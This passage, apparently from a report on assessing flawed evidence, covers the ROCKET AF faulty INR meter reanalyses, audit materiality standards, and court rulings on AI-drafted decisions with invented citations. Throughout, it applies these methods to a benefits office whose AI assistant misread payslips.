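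The trial had to show that the risk of stroke was no more than 46 percent higher with rivaroxaban than with warfarin. Among all enrolled patients, the estimated risk was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Bleeding was about equal with the two drugs. EMA's *Assessment report Xarelto* (2016) describes how Bayer recalculated these results at the agency's request. Patel, Hellkamp and Fox added another analysis on behalf of the trial's investigators in *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial* (2016). The table gives the number of patients with major or other clinically relevant bleeding per 100 patient-years. A ratio above 1 means more bleeding on rivaroxaban.

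| Analysis | Rivaroxaban | Warfarin | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 14.91 | 14.52 | 1.03 (0.96–1.11) |
| Without patients who had a condition listed in the maker's warning | 16.55 | 15.38 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Without patients whose meter and laboratory readings disagreed | 11.36 | 12.42 | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| With warfarin bleeding lowered to allow for the meter | 14.91 | 13.60 | 1.10 (none given) |

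Recalculating a result under different assumptions about the data is called sensitivity analysis. If the conclusion holds under every reasonable assumption, it probably does not depend on the flaw.

### Leaving out the suspect data

The simplest step is to remove the data that the flaw may have affected. In December 2014 the meter's maker, Alere, had warned that it could read low in patients with certain conditions, including severe anaemia, infections and inflammatory diseases. Two doctors searched the trial's records for these conditions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Bayer then excluded data in three ways. In one analysis it dropped only the periods when a condition could have affected a reading, in another it dropped every patient who had such a period before a bleed, a stroke or the end of follow-up, and in the third it dropped patients only if the event or the end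 of follow-up fell within such a period.

EMA thought the second method was the most relevant. It removed about 31 percent of patients. The bleeding ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.08, as one would expect if the meter had made rivaroxaban look safer than it was. But deaths from bleeding were still 57 percent lower on rivaroxaban, bleeding inside the skull was still 42 percent lower, and the stroke result changed little.

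Later evidence showed that Bayer had probably excluded the wrong patients. The trial had sent blood samples to a central laboratory at weeks 12 and 24 for another purpose, and EMA asked Bayer to compare the laboratory's values with the meter's. On average the meter read about 13 percent lower. At week 12 it put 34 percent of patients in a lower treatment range than the laboratory did, and only 4 percent in a higher one. The gap was about the same in patients with and without the listed conditions. EMA concluded that the first analyses seemed to have missed the discrepancies.

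Excluding flawed data is only as reliable as the explanation of the flaw. The benefits office believes its assistant misreads one kind of payslip. If it reviews only the files with that kind, it will miss any errors the assistant makes with others, so it should also check a random sample of the files it believes are sound.

A smaller Japanese trial, J-ROCKET AF, had used the same meter. *Point-of-Care Device for Warfarin Monitoring Used in the J-ROCKET AF Study* (Hori, Ohashi and colleagues, 2016) repeated Bayer's three exclusions and found ratios of bleeding risk on rivaroxaban to that on warfarin from 1.11 to 1.15, compared with 1.11 originally. It relied on the same list of conditions, two months after EMA had shown the list's weakness in the larger trial. The Japanese trial's limit was also generous, because the trial would have failed on bleeding only if the data could not rule out a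 risk twice as high on rivaroxaban as on warfarin. No confidence interval went above 1.49. Four of the five authors worked for Bayer or Johnson & Johnson.

#### When two readings disagree

The number of discrepant warfarin samples depended on how disagreement was defined. It was 13 percent under a technical standard that allows a gap of about 30 percent at most INR levels, and 38 percent when the readings were compared by treatment range. A meter reading of 2.9 against a laboratory value of 3.2 meets the technical standard, but only the meter reading is within the target range, and the laboratory value would need attention. A reading of 3.2 against 5.5 fails the standard, although both values indicate that the patient's blood clots too slowly. EMA called the technical criteria somewhat arbitrary and hard to interpret for dosing decisions. In a benefits office, too, a small error close to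 the income limit can matter more than a large one far from it.

In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the pharmacist J. Robert Powell singled out the most worrying group, patients whose INR was above 4 in the laboratory but below 3 on the meter. They accounted for 219 of the 767 laboratory samples above 4 at week 12. These patients were at high risk of bleeding, but their doctors saw a normal or low value. Powell asked how many patients had suffered a major bleed because of the error.

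Warfarin patients whose meter read too low at both visits had 14.63 bleeds per 100 patient-years, against 12.21 for other warfarin patients. Two facts suggest that the meter did not cause all of this difference. The extra warfarin prompted by low readings should have reduced strokes, but these patients had slightly more of them. Rivaroxaban patients with discrepant readings also bled more, although their dose never depended on the meter. Poor health might have caused both the discrepancies and the bleeding. EMA still accepted that the meter could have increased bleeding somewhat.

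The rivaroxaban patients were a control group that the flaw could not have harmed. An office can look for a similar group, such as applicants whose claims officials decided before the assistant's figure arrived. If, among these applicants, refusals were just as common for those with the troublesome payslip, something other than the misreading may explain part of the pattern.

Patel and colleagues removed everyone whose meter and laboratory readings disagreed, and the bleeding result then favoured rivaroxaban. The stroke result moved the other way, from 12 percent lower on rivaroxaban to 6 percent higher. The upper end of the interval was 45 percent higher, just inside the trial's limit of 46. The investigators called this consistent with the original result, which is true of the formal test but understates how close the result came to the limit. The analysis also missed many of the patients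 who did worst, because those who had a stroke or left the trial before week 12 had no pair of readings to compare. The paired samples covered 6 percent of all the meter tests, and the investigators acknowledged that a full answer would need pairs from the whole trial, which do not exist.

### Assuming a serious error

A regulator who cannot identify the spoiled data can assume that the flaw did about as much damage as the evidence allows, and see whether the conclusion holds. EMA asked Bayer to suppose that 34 percent of warfarin patients had misleadingly low readings, and that the whole difference in bleeding between 14.63 and 12.21 came from the meter. That makes the risk in the affected group about 1.2 times the risk in the rest. If r is the bleeding rate that warfarin patients would have had with a sound meter, the observed rate is

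14.52 = r × (1 + 0.34 × (1.2 − 1)),

which gives r ≈ 13.6. Rivaroxaban's rate of 14.91 is about 10 percent higher than that, where the original gap was 3 percent. The ratio for fatal bleeding went from 0.50 to 0.55, and the one for bleeding inside the skull did not change.

The assumption was pessimistic in blaming the meter for differences that probably came partly from patients' health, but optimistic in treating two visits as typical of a trial that lasted well over a year for most patients. EMA also did not say beforehand what ratio would have changed its conclusion. Without such a figure, a reviewer can call almost any shift "small". To avoid this, statisticians sometimes calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then ask whether an error that large is believable.

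### Comparing with independent trials

Finally, EMA looked at trials that had not used the faulty meter. In the main trials of three rival drugs, between 3.1 and 3.6 percent of warfarin patients had major bleeding, compared with 3.5 percent in ROCKET AF. If the meter had caused many extra bleeds, one might expect a higher rate in ROCKET AF. In trials of rivaroxaban for clots in the legs and lungs, which measured INR in other ways, major bleeding was also less common with rivaroxaban than with the comparison treatment.

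A normal-looking total can, however, hide two errors that cancel out. EMA noted that many warfarin patients in ROCKET AF had INR values below the target range, which would have reduced bleeding and offset the effect of excessive doses. But those values came from the faulty meter, which made some patients look under-treated when they were not. At week 12, 34 percent of patients were below the range according to the meter, compared with only 24 percent according to the laboratory.

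In February 2016 EMA concluded that the balance of benefits and risks was unchanged. It also decided not to add the recalculated figures to the product information, because they would confuse doctors more than help them. That was reasonable, given how many assumptions the figures were based on, but it left the product information with no mention of the problem.

The US Food and Drug Administration reached the same conclusion in October, describing the effects on strokes and bleeding as "minimal" (FDA, 2016). The agency thought it "quite likely" that the meter had led to higher warfarin doses, but expected only a modest effect on patients, according to Fierce Pharma's *Countering Xarelto critics, FDA backs clot buster's benefits despite study's faulty device*. Martin Rose, an FDA reviewer, argued that a working meter would have led to more strokes and less bleeding on warfarin, though the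 reduction in bleeding would not have been enough to change the balance (Healio's *FDA*, 2016).

### What the regulators had not been told

These analyses depended almost entirely on data from the companies that sell the drug. In September 2016, *Manufacturer failed to disclose faulty device in rivaroxaban trial* (Cohen, 2016), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, reported that doctors in the trial had raised concerns about the meter soon after the trial began. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company that ran the trial, set up a programme to recheck readings but did not share the resulting data with the FDA before approval, or with the board that monitored patients' safety. Bayer executives knew about the concerns but not about the recheck programme. Bayer denied withholding safety data.

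Seven months earlier, EMA had accepted Bayer's explanation that it learned only in September 2015 that Alere's warning applied to the trial. This was plausible because Alere had drawn up its list of affected products from a database that began in 2009, and the trial's meters had gone on sale in 2006. But the explanation covered only the formal warning, not whether Bayer already knew that doctors distrusted the readings. EMA also reminded Bayer that sponsors must be able to trace data from the devices they use, even after a trial ends.

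*FDA Says Faulty Devices Had "Minimal" Impact on Trial*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, points out that the FDA was reviewing its own approval and that its commissioner, Robert Califf, had co-chaired the committee that designed the trial. Califf took no part in the review. Guido Rasi, then head of the EMA, told CBS News that it "would be nice to have some independent study". An office that investigates its own assistant has the same conflict of interest, and its finding of "no effect" would be easier to believe if an outsider could rerun the analysis.

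This weakens the argument that regulators had allowed for everything known about the flaw, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion about rivaroxaban was wrong.

### When the data cannot be trusted at all

Sensitivity analysis needs some data that the reviewer can trust. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, India, had manipulated heart tracings in studies of generic medicines over at least five years. These studies tested whether a generic delivered the same amount of drug to the blood as the original product. The tracings only checked the volunteers' health, so a reviewer who considered only whether the flaw changed the results might have ignored them. EMA reasoned that manipulation by so many people for so long cast doubt on everything the site had produced.

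In January 2015 EMA recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients or failed to work. More than 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had adequate data from elsewhere, and national authorities could delay a suspension where patients had no good alternative. Companies could get a suspension lifted by supplying reliable new data. In 2024 EMA took a similar approach to generics tested by Synapse Labs, another Indian contractor, after Spanish inspectors found irregularities in its data.

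This comes close to an integrity test but works more like a change in the burden of proof. EMA discarded the site's studies without asking whether each was false, then let a product stand if independent evidence supported it. An office could likewise disregard all of a tampered assistant's outputs, including the plausible ones, and keep a decision only where the original documents support it. The comparison with GVK is weaker for an honest mistake with a known cause, and the FDA has a separate policy for applications affected by wrongful acts. But the comparison also fits an accidental flaw if the office has no logs to analyse.

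When regulators suspend a generic, patients can usually take another version of the same drug. People who lose a benefit have no such substitute, so an office that applied the GVK approach to benefit awards would need to keep paying while it checked them.

### Rating an AI model before anyone uses it

The FDA has also begun to consider how much testing an AI model needs when companies use it in the evidence they submit. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks companies to define the question the model helps to answer and the model's exact role, then rate the model's risk on two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the resulting decision were wrong.

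In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to predict which trial participants can safely go home without a day of hospital monitoring. The model alone would decide who goes home, so its influence is high, and a mistake could kill someone, so the consequence is high too. In a second example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. Staff also measure a sample of vials before release, which reduces the model's influence. The FDA took the ideas of influence and consequence from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

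FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025. It is not binding, its pages are marked "Not for Implementation", and the US health department's guidance database lists it as a draft. In July 2026, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Any final version may have a different title, since FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under a presidential order. The draft advises companies and does not govern how FDA staff use their own tools. One of those tools, Elsa, is much closer to the benefits assistant. It is a language model that helps with reviews by writing and summarising reports.

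The two factors are useful after a flaw comes to light, but they mean something different then. Before use, model influence is a prediction about how people will work. An office might rate its assistant as low-influence because it expects an official to check every payslip. Afterwards, it can find out whether the official did. If the logs show that nobody opened the payslips, the actual influence was high. An office should not be able to avoid a review by relying on its early rating.

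Decision consequence also becomes more specific once an office finds the flaw. Before then, the office has to plan for the worst result, perhaps a family losing its home. Afterwards, it can see who lost money and who was refused but appealed successfully a week later. It also knows whether the output was wrong, which neither factor measures. A model with high influence over a serious decision may have given the right figure in most cases, and those decisions have no output effect to correct. A high rating is therefore a good reason to check a file early, but not to cancel the decision in it.

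### One conclusion or thousands of people

Regulators studying ROCKET AF had to judge one conclusion, that rivaroxaban was an acceptable alternative to warfarin. That conclusion could hold even if the meter had harmed some patients in the trial. Under the pessimistic assumption that EMA tested, the meter would account for about 6 percent of bleeding in the warfarin group, or roughly 90 of the 1,449 warfarin patients who had a significant bleed. The true number may be much smaller, but Powell's question about individual patients was fair. The regulators did not need to answer it to decide whether the drug should stay on sale.

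A benefits office needs to know which individual decisions a flaw changed. If the misread payslips changed 90 decisions out of 20,000, the overall refusal rate would barely move, and a report on the assistant's general performance might reach the same conclusion as before. But 90 applicants would still have been wrongly refused. An average can hide such harm whenever each person depends on a separate decision. The regulators' question, whether the overall conclusion still holds, suits an office that used the assistant's figures for a collective purpose, such as forecasting next year's budget.

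Drug regulators' methods can still work on a single applicant's file. Suppose the monthly income limit is 2,000 euros and the assistant mistook the year-to-date total on a June payslip for one month's pay. If the applicant started in January and earned about the same each month, their monthly pay was roughly a sixth of the recorded figure. An applicant refused with a recorded income of 15,000 euros earned about 2,500 a month and was over the limit anyway. One refused with 9,000 earned about 1,500, so the flaw probably changed the result. One recorded at 12,500 comes out just above the limit, but a single bonus earlier in the year could mean their usual pay was below it, so an official has to check the payslip.

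## How do auditors decide that errors are large enough to matter?

EMA reviewed the faulty meter without first saying how large a distortion would change its conclusion. Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, and before they start testing, they have to set a figure for how much error would mislead a reader. They need this figure because nearly every set of accounts contains some mistakes and nobody can read every invoice.

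### What a reasonable reader would find important

American courts take their definition of materiality from a takeover dispute. National Industries had bought 34 percent of the voting shares in TSC Industries and put five people on TSC's ten-member board. It then offered its own shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) for everything TSC owned. TSC's shareholders approved, but one of them, Northway, sued because the document asking for their votes had left out facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board and that an investment bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25.

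A lower court found the omissions material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider them important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court thought this test was too easy to meet, and that managers who feared liability for every such omission would bury shareholders in trivial information. It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Because shareholders already knew about the 34 percent and the five directors, the omissions were not so obviously important that a judge could decide the point without a trial, and the Court sent the case back.

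Northway did not have to prove that the missing facts would have changed anyone's vote. The Court reasoned that nobody can prove this with certainty, and that doubts should favour the shareholders because management controls what the document contains. An official who reads an AI assistant's output is in a similar position. By the Court's test, a false income figure is material if a reasonable official would have given it real weight, even if the official would have refused the claim anyway. This is closer to the *Kotteakos* test, which concerns an error's influence on the jury, than to *Strickland*, which concerns the result. Meeting the Court's test is a good reason to reopen a file, but it does not show that the error changed the decision.

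Auditors use similar definitions. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), errors are material if one could reasonably expect them, alone or together, to influence the economic decisions people make using the accounts. The British regulator's version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), keeps that wording. For companies listed in the United States, the audit regulator's standard, PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), repeats the Supreme Court's test and requires the auditor to turn it into a specified amount of money.

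### Two limits and the gap between them

An auditor chooses a benchmark that readers of the accounts care about, usually profit for a manufacturer, and takes a percentage of it. The FRC gives 5 percent of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer, and 1 percent of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. If a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of $20 million, 5 percent gives an overall materiality of $1 million, the amount of error above which the auditor would normally consider the accounts misleading.

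An auditor who looked only for single errors of $1 million or more could miss two errors of $600,000, together worth $1.2 million. The auditor therefore tests to a lower limit, called performance materiality. American auditors set a "tolerable misstatement" for each account for the same reason. The standards do not fix a percentage, so the auditor uses judgement, based partly on how many errors turned up in earlier years. At 75 percent, the limit is $750,000, and the remaining $250,000 leaves room for errors that the auditor has missed or the company has not corrected. The FRC uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that such errors add up to more than overall materiality.

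Some items, such as directors' pay or the company's dealings with its owners' relatives, need a lower limit because readers care about smaller amounts there. Auditors also have to record their limits and reasons, and revise a limit if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different one. An office that reviews AI-assisted decisions could easily record its own limits and reasons before it sees any results.

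### From a sample to the whole

The manufacturer has $40 million of sales invoices. The auditor checks a representative $2 million of them and finds that they overstate sales by $30,000. The unchecked invoices probably contain similar errors, so the auditor projects the result to all of them:

$30,000 × ($40 million ÷ $2 million) = $600,000.

This is below $750,000, but a different sample might have given $400,000 or $900,000. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, gives an example with a limit of $50,000. If the projected error is $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true amount is within the limit, but if the projection is close to $50,000, the risk that the true amount exceeds the limit may be too high.

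The auditor has also found $450,000 of uncorrected errors elsewhere in the accounts that overstate profit. Neither this amount nor the $600,000 exceeds performance materiality, but together they come to $1.05 million, which exceeds overall materiality. The auditor has found only $480,000 of that total, but PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) requires auditors to add up their best estimate of the total error, not just the errors they found. Correcting the $30,000 in the sample would reduce the total only to $1.02 million. To get clearly below the limit, the company has to search the remaining invoices or correct the other errors.

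PCAOB does not allow auditors to assume that an error in a sample is isolated, even if a company in this position argues that it was a one-off. AUASB, the Australian standards board, lets them treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further checks have made them highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the items. VA might have dealt with the omissions in its survivors' decisions sooner if staff had followed such a rule when an analyst reported the problem in 2020.

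The AUASB also requires auditors to count an item as an error if they cannot check it by any suitable method. When estimating errors, an office that followed this rule would count a decision as wrong if it had lost both the log and the payslip. This would stop missing records from making the assistant look more accurate, though it would not prove that the applicant deserved the benefit. The PCAOB's rule is milder. Auditors work out whether their conclusion would change if the missing items were wrong, and look for other evidence if it would.

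The benefits office can project from a sample in the same way. Suppose it has 20,000 affected decisions, rereads 400 chosen at random, and finds four refused applicants who would have qualified with the right income. That projects to 200 wrongful refusals, but with only four cases in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 55 to 500. The office can get a better estimate for the same work by dividing the files into groups, such as those with and without the troublesome payslip, and sampling each group separately.

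The sample must also come from the right files. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find bills a company never recorded by checking the bills it did record. Similarly, a sample of signed refusals would miss applicants who withdrew after an official told them the inflated figure. A random sample can also easily miss errors that someone has aimed at a few people.

### Why 5 percent is only a starting point

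*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that an error below 5 percent can still be material. By the 1990s, some companies and auditors were treating any error that small as immaterial unless the circumstances were outrageous. The bulletin gives the example of a company that overstated its profit by 4 percent and judged the error acceptable. The staff disagreed, accepting 5 percent as a first step but finding no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on it alone. The bulletin also lists circumstances in which a small error can be material. Staff bulletins are not binding Commission rules, but AS 2810 contains a similar list.

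Suppose the manufacturer's managers get a bonus only if profit reaches $20 million, and the true profit is $19.9 million. An error that overstates profit by $100,000, or half a percent, earns them the bonus. A small error can also hide a broken loan condition, a missed forecast, a declining trend or an illegal payment. The staff also would not assume that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial.

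A small error can also turn a loss into a profit. If a company that usually earns $20 million roughly breaks even one year, the auditor may still base materiality on its normal profit, which keeps the limit at $1 million. A $400,000 error that turns a $300,000 loss into a $100,000 profit is well below that limit, but investors would care about it far more than about one that raised profit from $20 million to $20.4 million. For the same reason, the harm done by an average error of 2 percent in recorded income depends on how many applicants have incomes near the benefits office's cutoff.

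In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court also rejected a statistical cut-off. A drug manufacturer had argued that reports of harm from a product are material only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court applied the "total mix" test instead, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. An office should not dismiss five well-documented complaints about its assistant just because five are too few for a significance test.

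Auditors also treat an amount differently if it can have more than one reasonable value. A payslip has one correct total, but if an assistant rates an applicant's need for care from 1 to 10, several ratings may be defensible. Under AS 2810, the auditor counts an estimate outside the reasonable range as an error and measures it from the nearest reasonable value. An estimate inside the range is ordinarily not an error, but auditors must still check whether the estimates all lean in one direction. This check is important for AI systems because an assistant that put every applicant at the bottom of the reasonable range might cause many refusals, although an inspector who read the files one at a time would find nothing clearly wrong.

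### Errors that build up over several years

Now suppose the manufacturer's only error is recording a $300,000 expense every year for a bill it doesn't owe. Each year's profit is $300,000 too low, and the debt on its balance sheet grows by the same amount.

| Year | Error in this year's profit | Total error on the balance sheet | Part from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
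| 2 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |

Accountants have two ways to measure the error in year 4. The "rollover" method counts only what went wrong this year, $300,000, well below the $1 million limit. The "iron curtain" method counts the amount needed to correct the balance sheet now, $1.2 million, which is above the limit. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) told companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either one gives a material amount. SEC staff had seen companies use the rollover method until the accumulated error was too large to correct in one year, and then propose leaving it on the balance sheet forever.

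The iron curtain method has a weakness of its own. If the company removes the whole $1.2 million in year 4, the balance sheet is right, but $900,000 of the correction belongs to earlier years and makes this year's profit look too high. How the company should correct the error depends on whether that distortion is material and on whether the earlier accounts were already misleading:

- With a limit of $1 million, and nothing else to make the $900,000 important, the company can put the whole correction in this year's accounts.
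- If profit has fallen to $16 million and the limit to $800,000, the $900,000 would distort this year's accounts too much. The company should correct the earlier years' figures, but it can wait until it next files them and does not have to amend its old reports.
- If nobody notices the error until year 5, the company has already published year 4 accounts with a $1.2 million error. If those accounts were materially wrong once all the circumstances are considered, the company has to restate them, which means issuing corrected figures for that year.

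Benefits can go wrong in the same gradual way. If a flaw costs a recipient 20 euros a month, each payment looks nearly right, but after four years the recipient has lost 960 euros. The office should look at the total as well as the latest payment. If it counts the 960 euros as income in the month it repays them, it may push the recipient over the income limit and create a new error. The office might wait until the next scheduled review to correct a small mistake in a continuing award, as a company can wait until its next filing. A refused applicant has no next review, so the office has to go back to the original decision.

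### When a problem is pervasive

If the manufacturer refuses to correct the $1.05 million of errors, the auditor has to decide how strongly to warn readers. Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, this depends on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if its effects spread beyond particular items, if the affected items make up a substantial part of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures fundamental to understanding the accounts.

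If an error is material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning the accounts are fair except for the problem described. If it is also pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, meaning the accounts as a whole are not fair. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence and errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor declines to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole may not approve individual parts of them in the same report.

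The misread payslip calls for something like a qualified opinion, because the office can stand by all its decisions except those that used the kind of payslip the assistant misread. A flaw in an assistant that summarised every document and drafted every assessment could be pervasive, because it might affect how the office assessed an applicant's income, household and health. If the office had also kept no records, its position would resemble a disclaimer of opinion, because it could not tell whether its decisions were right.

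Pervasiveness differs from the courts' idea of a structural error because it depends on how far an error's effects spread, or might spread. An adverse opinion warns people not to rely on a company's accounts, but it does not cancel any of the company's sales. An office that finds a pervasive flaw should likewise stop relying on the affected files until someone has checked them, but it still has to decide what to do with each one.

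### What totals and averages leave out

Suppose an assistant's flaw leads officials to refuse 100 eligible applicants and accept 100 ineligible ones, with 500 euros a month at stake for each. The office still spends the correct total. Auditors are cautious about letting such errors offset each other. Under SEC staff guidance, a company that has materially overstated its revenue cannot excuse this by overstating its expenses by the same amount, and the same rule appears in the British and Irish standard reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Once auditors have considered each error separately, though, they may let opposite errors cancel out within a total, since a reader who needs only the total is not misled. But the refused applicants get nothing from the money that went to ineligible ones, so the office should count wrongful refusals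 and wrongful grants separately and not report only the difference.

Correcting most of the errors is also less useful to a benefits office than to a company. If the manufacturer corrects enough invoices to bring the total error well below $1 million, investors can rely on the accounts even though some invoices are still wrong. But when the office finds 150 of an estimated 200 people it wrongly refused, the other 50 are no better off. PCAOB requires auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample. Applied to a benefit that people depend on to live, that rule could mean checking every refusal the flaw might have caused. A sample can still show whether a full search is needed and where to begin.

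Auditors set materiality for readers as a group. Under the FRC's standard, the possible effect on "specific individual users, whose needs may vary widely, is not considered". This works for investors, who all read the same accounts, and an auditor could hardly set a different limit for each one. But an applicant depends on one decision, and an error rate of 1 percent does not reduce the harm to a person who is wrongly refused.

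The office's own accounts might show no sign of a problem. If it spends 100 million euros a year and its auditor sets overall materiality at 1 percent of spending, the limit is 1 million euros. The office could wrongly deny 160 people 500 euros a month for a year, and the 960,000 euros it failed to pay would still be below that limit. A clean audit is therefore not evidence that the office treated each applicant correctly. The FRC expects auditors of public bodies to consider what legislators and the public need to know, so an auditor who learned of the refusals might well report them even though the amount is below the limit.

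Some errors in individual decisions may still be worth ignoring, because corrections cost money. SEC staff quote a former chairman, Harold Williams, who said of companies' internal controls that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". An office that spends two hours correcting a single underpayment of 3 euros is probably wasting its staff's time. But the SEC staff also thought a company was unlikely to be acting reasonably if it left an error in its books when correcting it would take little money or time, and an office can often run old payslips through corrected software cheaply. An office can therefore reasonably set a minimum individual loss for making corrections, but it should not ignore a serious loss just because few people suffered it.

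## What have courts done with decisions written or steered by AI?

Courts have begun to rule on decisions that AI helped to write or select. Most have looked at who really made the decision and how much of the reasoning came from the software. They have not asked what the decision-maker would have done if the output had been sound, which an outcome test would require.

### An arbitration award built on invented cases

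The most detailed judgment is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. Osman's association, ARIHQ, gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

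Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. A Quebec court can annul an arbitrator's award only on a few grounds, and it may not reconsider whether the arbitrator got the law right. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code does not allow a contract to change the legal time limit for suing, and that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because AI seemed to have drafted the award.

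They lost on the first ground. In a real 2012 case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted a clause that required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. It reasoned that the right to sue does not arise until the contractor gives notice, so the clause does not shorten the time to sue. The Superior Court concluded that the arbitrator's result was compatible with public policy.

They won on the second. The arbitrator's own reasoning cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. The nearest match for the earlier award was a labour tribunal's ruling on a statutory 30-day limit, which could not show that a contractual one was valid. Every other case the arbitrator cited appeared only in the summary of each side's arguments.

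The court could annul an award for a breach of procedure only if the breach was significant. A formal error that could not have caused prejudice or affected the outcome at all was not enough. The court then had to consider the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award.

Every authority behind the reasoning was fictitious, so the court found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated the writing of the reasons and failed to check the result. The delegation was a breach because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's judgement. The court treated writing the reasons as part of judging, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may use clerks and research assistants, but must remain responsible for the reasons.

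The court thought this breach was likely to damage the parties' confidence in the outcome and in arbitration generally. The invented cases were central to the award's reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that a more careful check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The court concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly. It annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

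#### Did the invented cases change the result?

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first half of the judgment. If real precedent already allowed such a notice requirement, an arbitrator with sound research might have cited the 2012 case and dismissed the claim anyway. It is therefore doubtful that the flaw changed the decision, though it obviously affected the output.

The two halves can be reconciled, because the public policy ground required the court to decide only whether Quebec law could tolerate the result. Many mistaken awards would pass that test, and the court never said that the arbitrator was right. It rejected the arbitrator's reasoning that the 90-day limit was a valid "forfeiture" clause, saying that a forfeiture has to come from a statute. It had also heard that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. A different result was therefore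 possible, although the court mentioned neither point when it assessed the effect on the award.

Even so, the court simplified that assessment by moving from what a party could reasonably believe to what had probably happened, without estimating how this arbitrator would have decided with real authorities. Under a rule like England's "highly likely" test, the health authority could have argued that the 2012 case would have led to the same dismissal, and the award might have survived.

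Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a legal commentary, describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. It overstates what the court established when it finds a direct causal link between the false authorities and the outcome. The false authorities clearly shaped the written reasons, but the court only inferred that they shaped the result.

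This could matter in other countries because Quebec's rule closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. According to Wolters Kluwer, some courts applying the Convention ask whether an irregularity caused substantial injustice, while others require the party resisting the award to show that the outcome would have been different. Osman would have had a much harder case under the second approach.

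The court also had to infer that the arbitrator had used AI. The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of it, but the court replied that a civil case needs only proof on the balance of probabilities. Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence that software reached the conclusion, because an arbitrator could have decided from the dates alone that the claim was late and then asked a chatbot for support. On the court's view of reasons, that would be little defence, because an arbitrator who leaves the justification to someone else never tests the first impression.

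#### When AI drafting might not matter

The Quebec Superior Court added that not every award with a wrong reference or some AI drafting should have the same outcome. The result might differ if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a less important issue, or if another standard of review applied. A court hearing an ordinary appeal looks for errors, and a court reviewing a public body's decision may ask whether it was reasonable, so either might uphold a sound decision despite a faulty procedure.

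Oddly, an arbitration award may be easier to annul for AI drafting than most other decisions, even though courts are supposed to interfere with awards less. This is because a court that is not allowed to check whether an award is correct cannot uphold it for being correct. The benefits office can check its own decisions, so it has less reason to rely on the Quebec court's indirect way of judging the effect.

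### Court orders with false citations

Two weeks later, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled an order without considering the effect of the order's errors. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. According to the opinion, published as FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI software to draft the state's response and a proposed order refusing the request, and she did not check the citations. The trial judge then issued an order that was largely Leslie's work.

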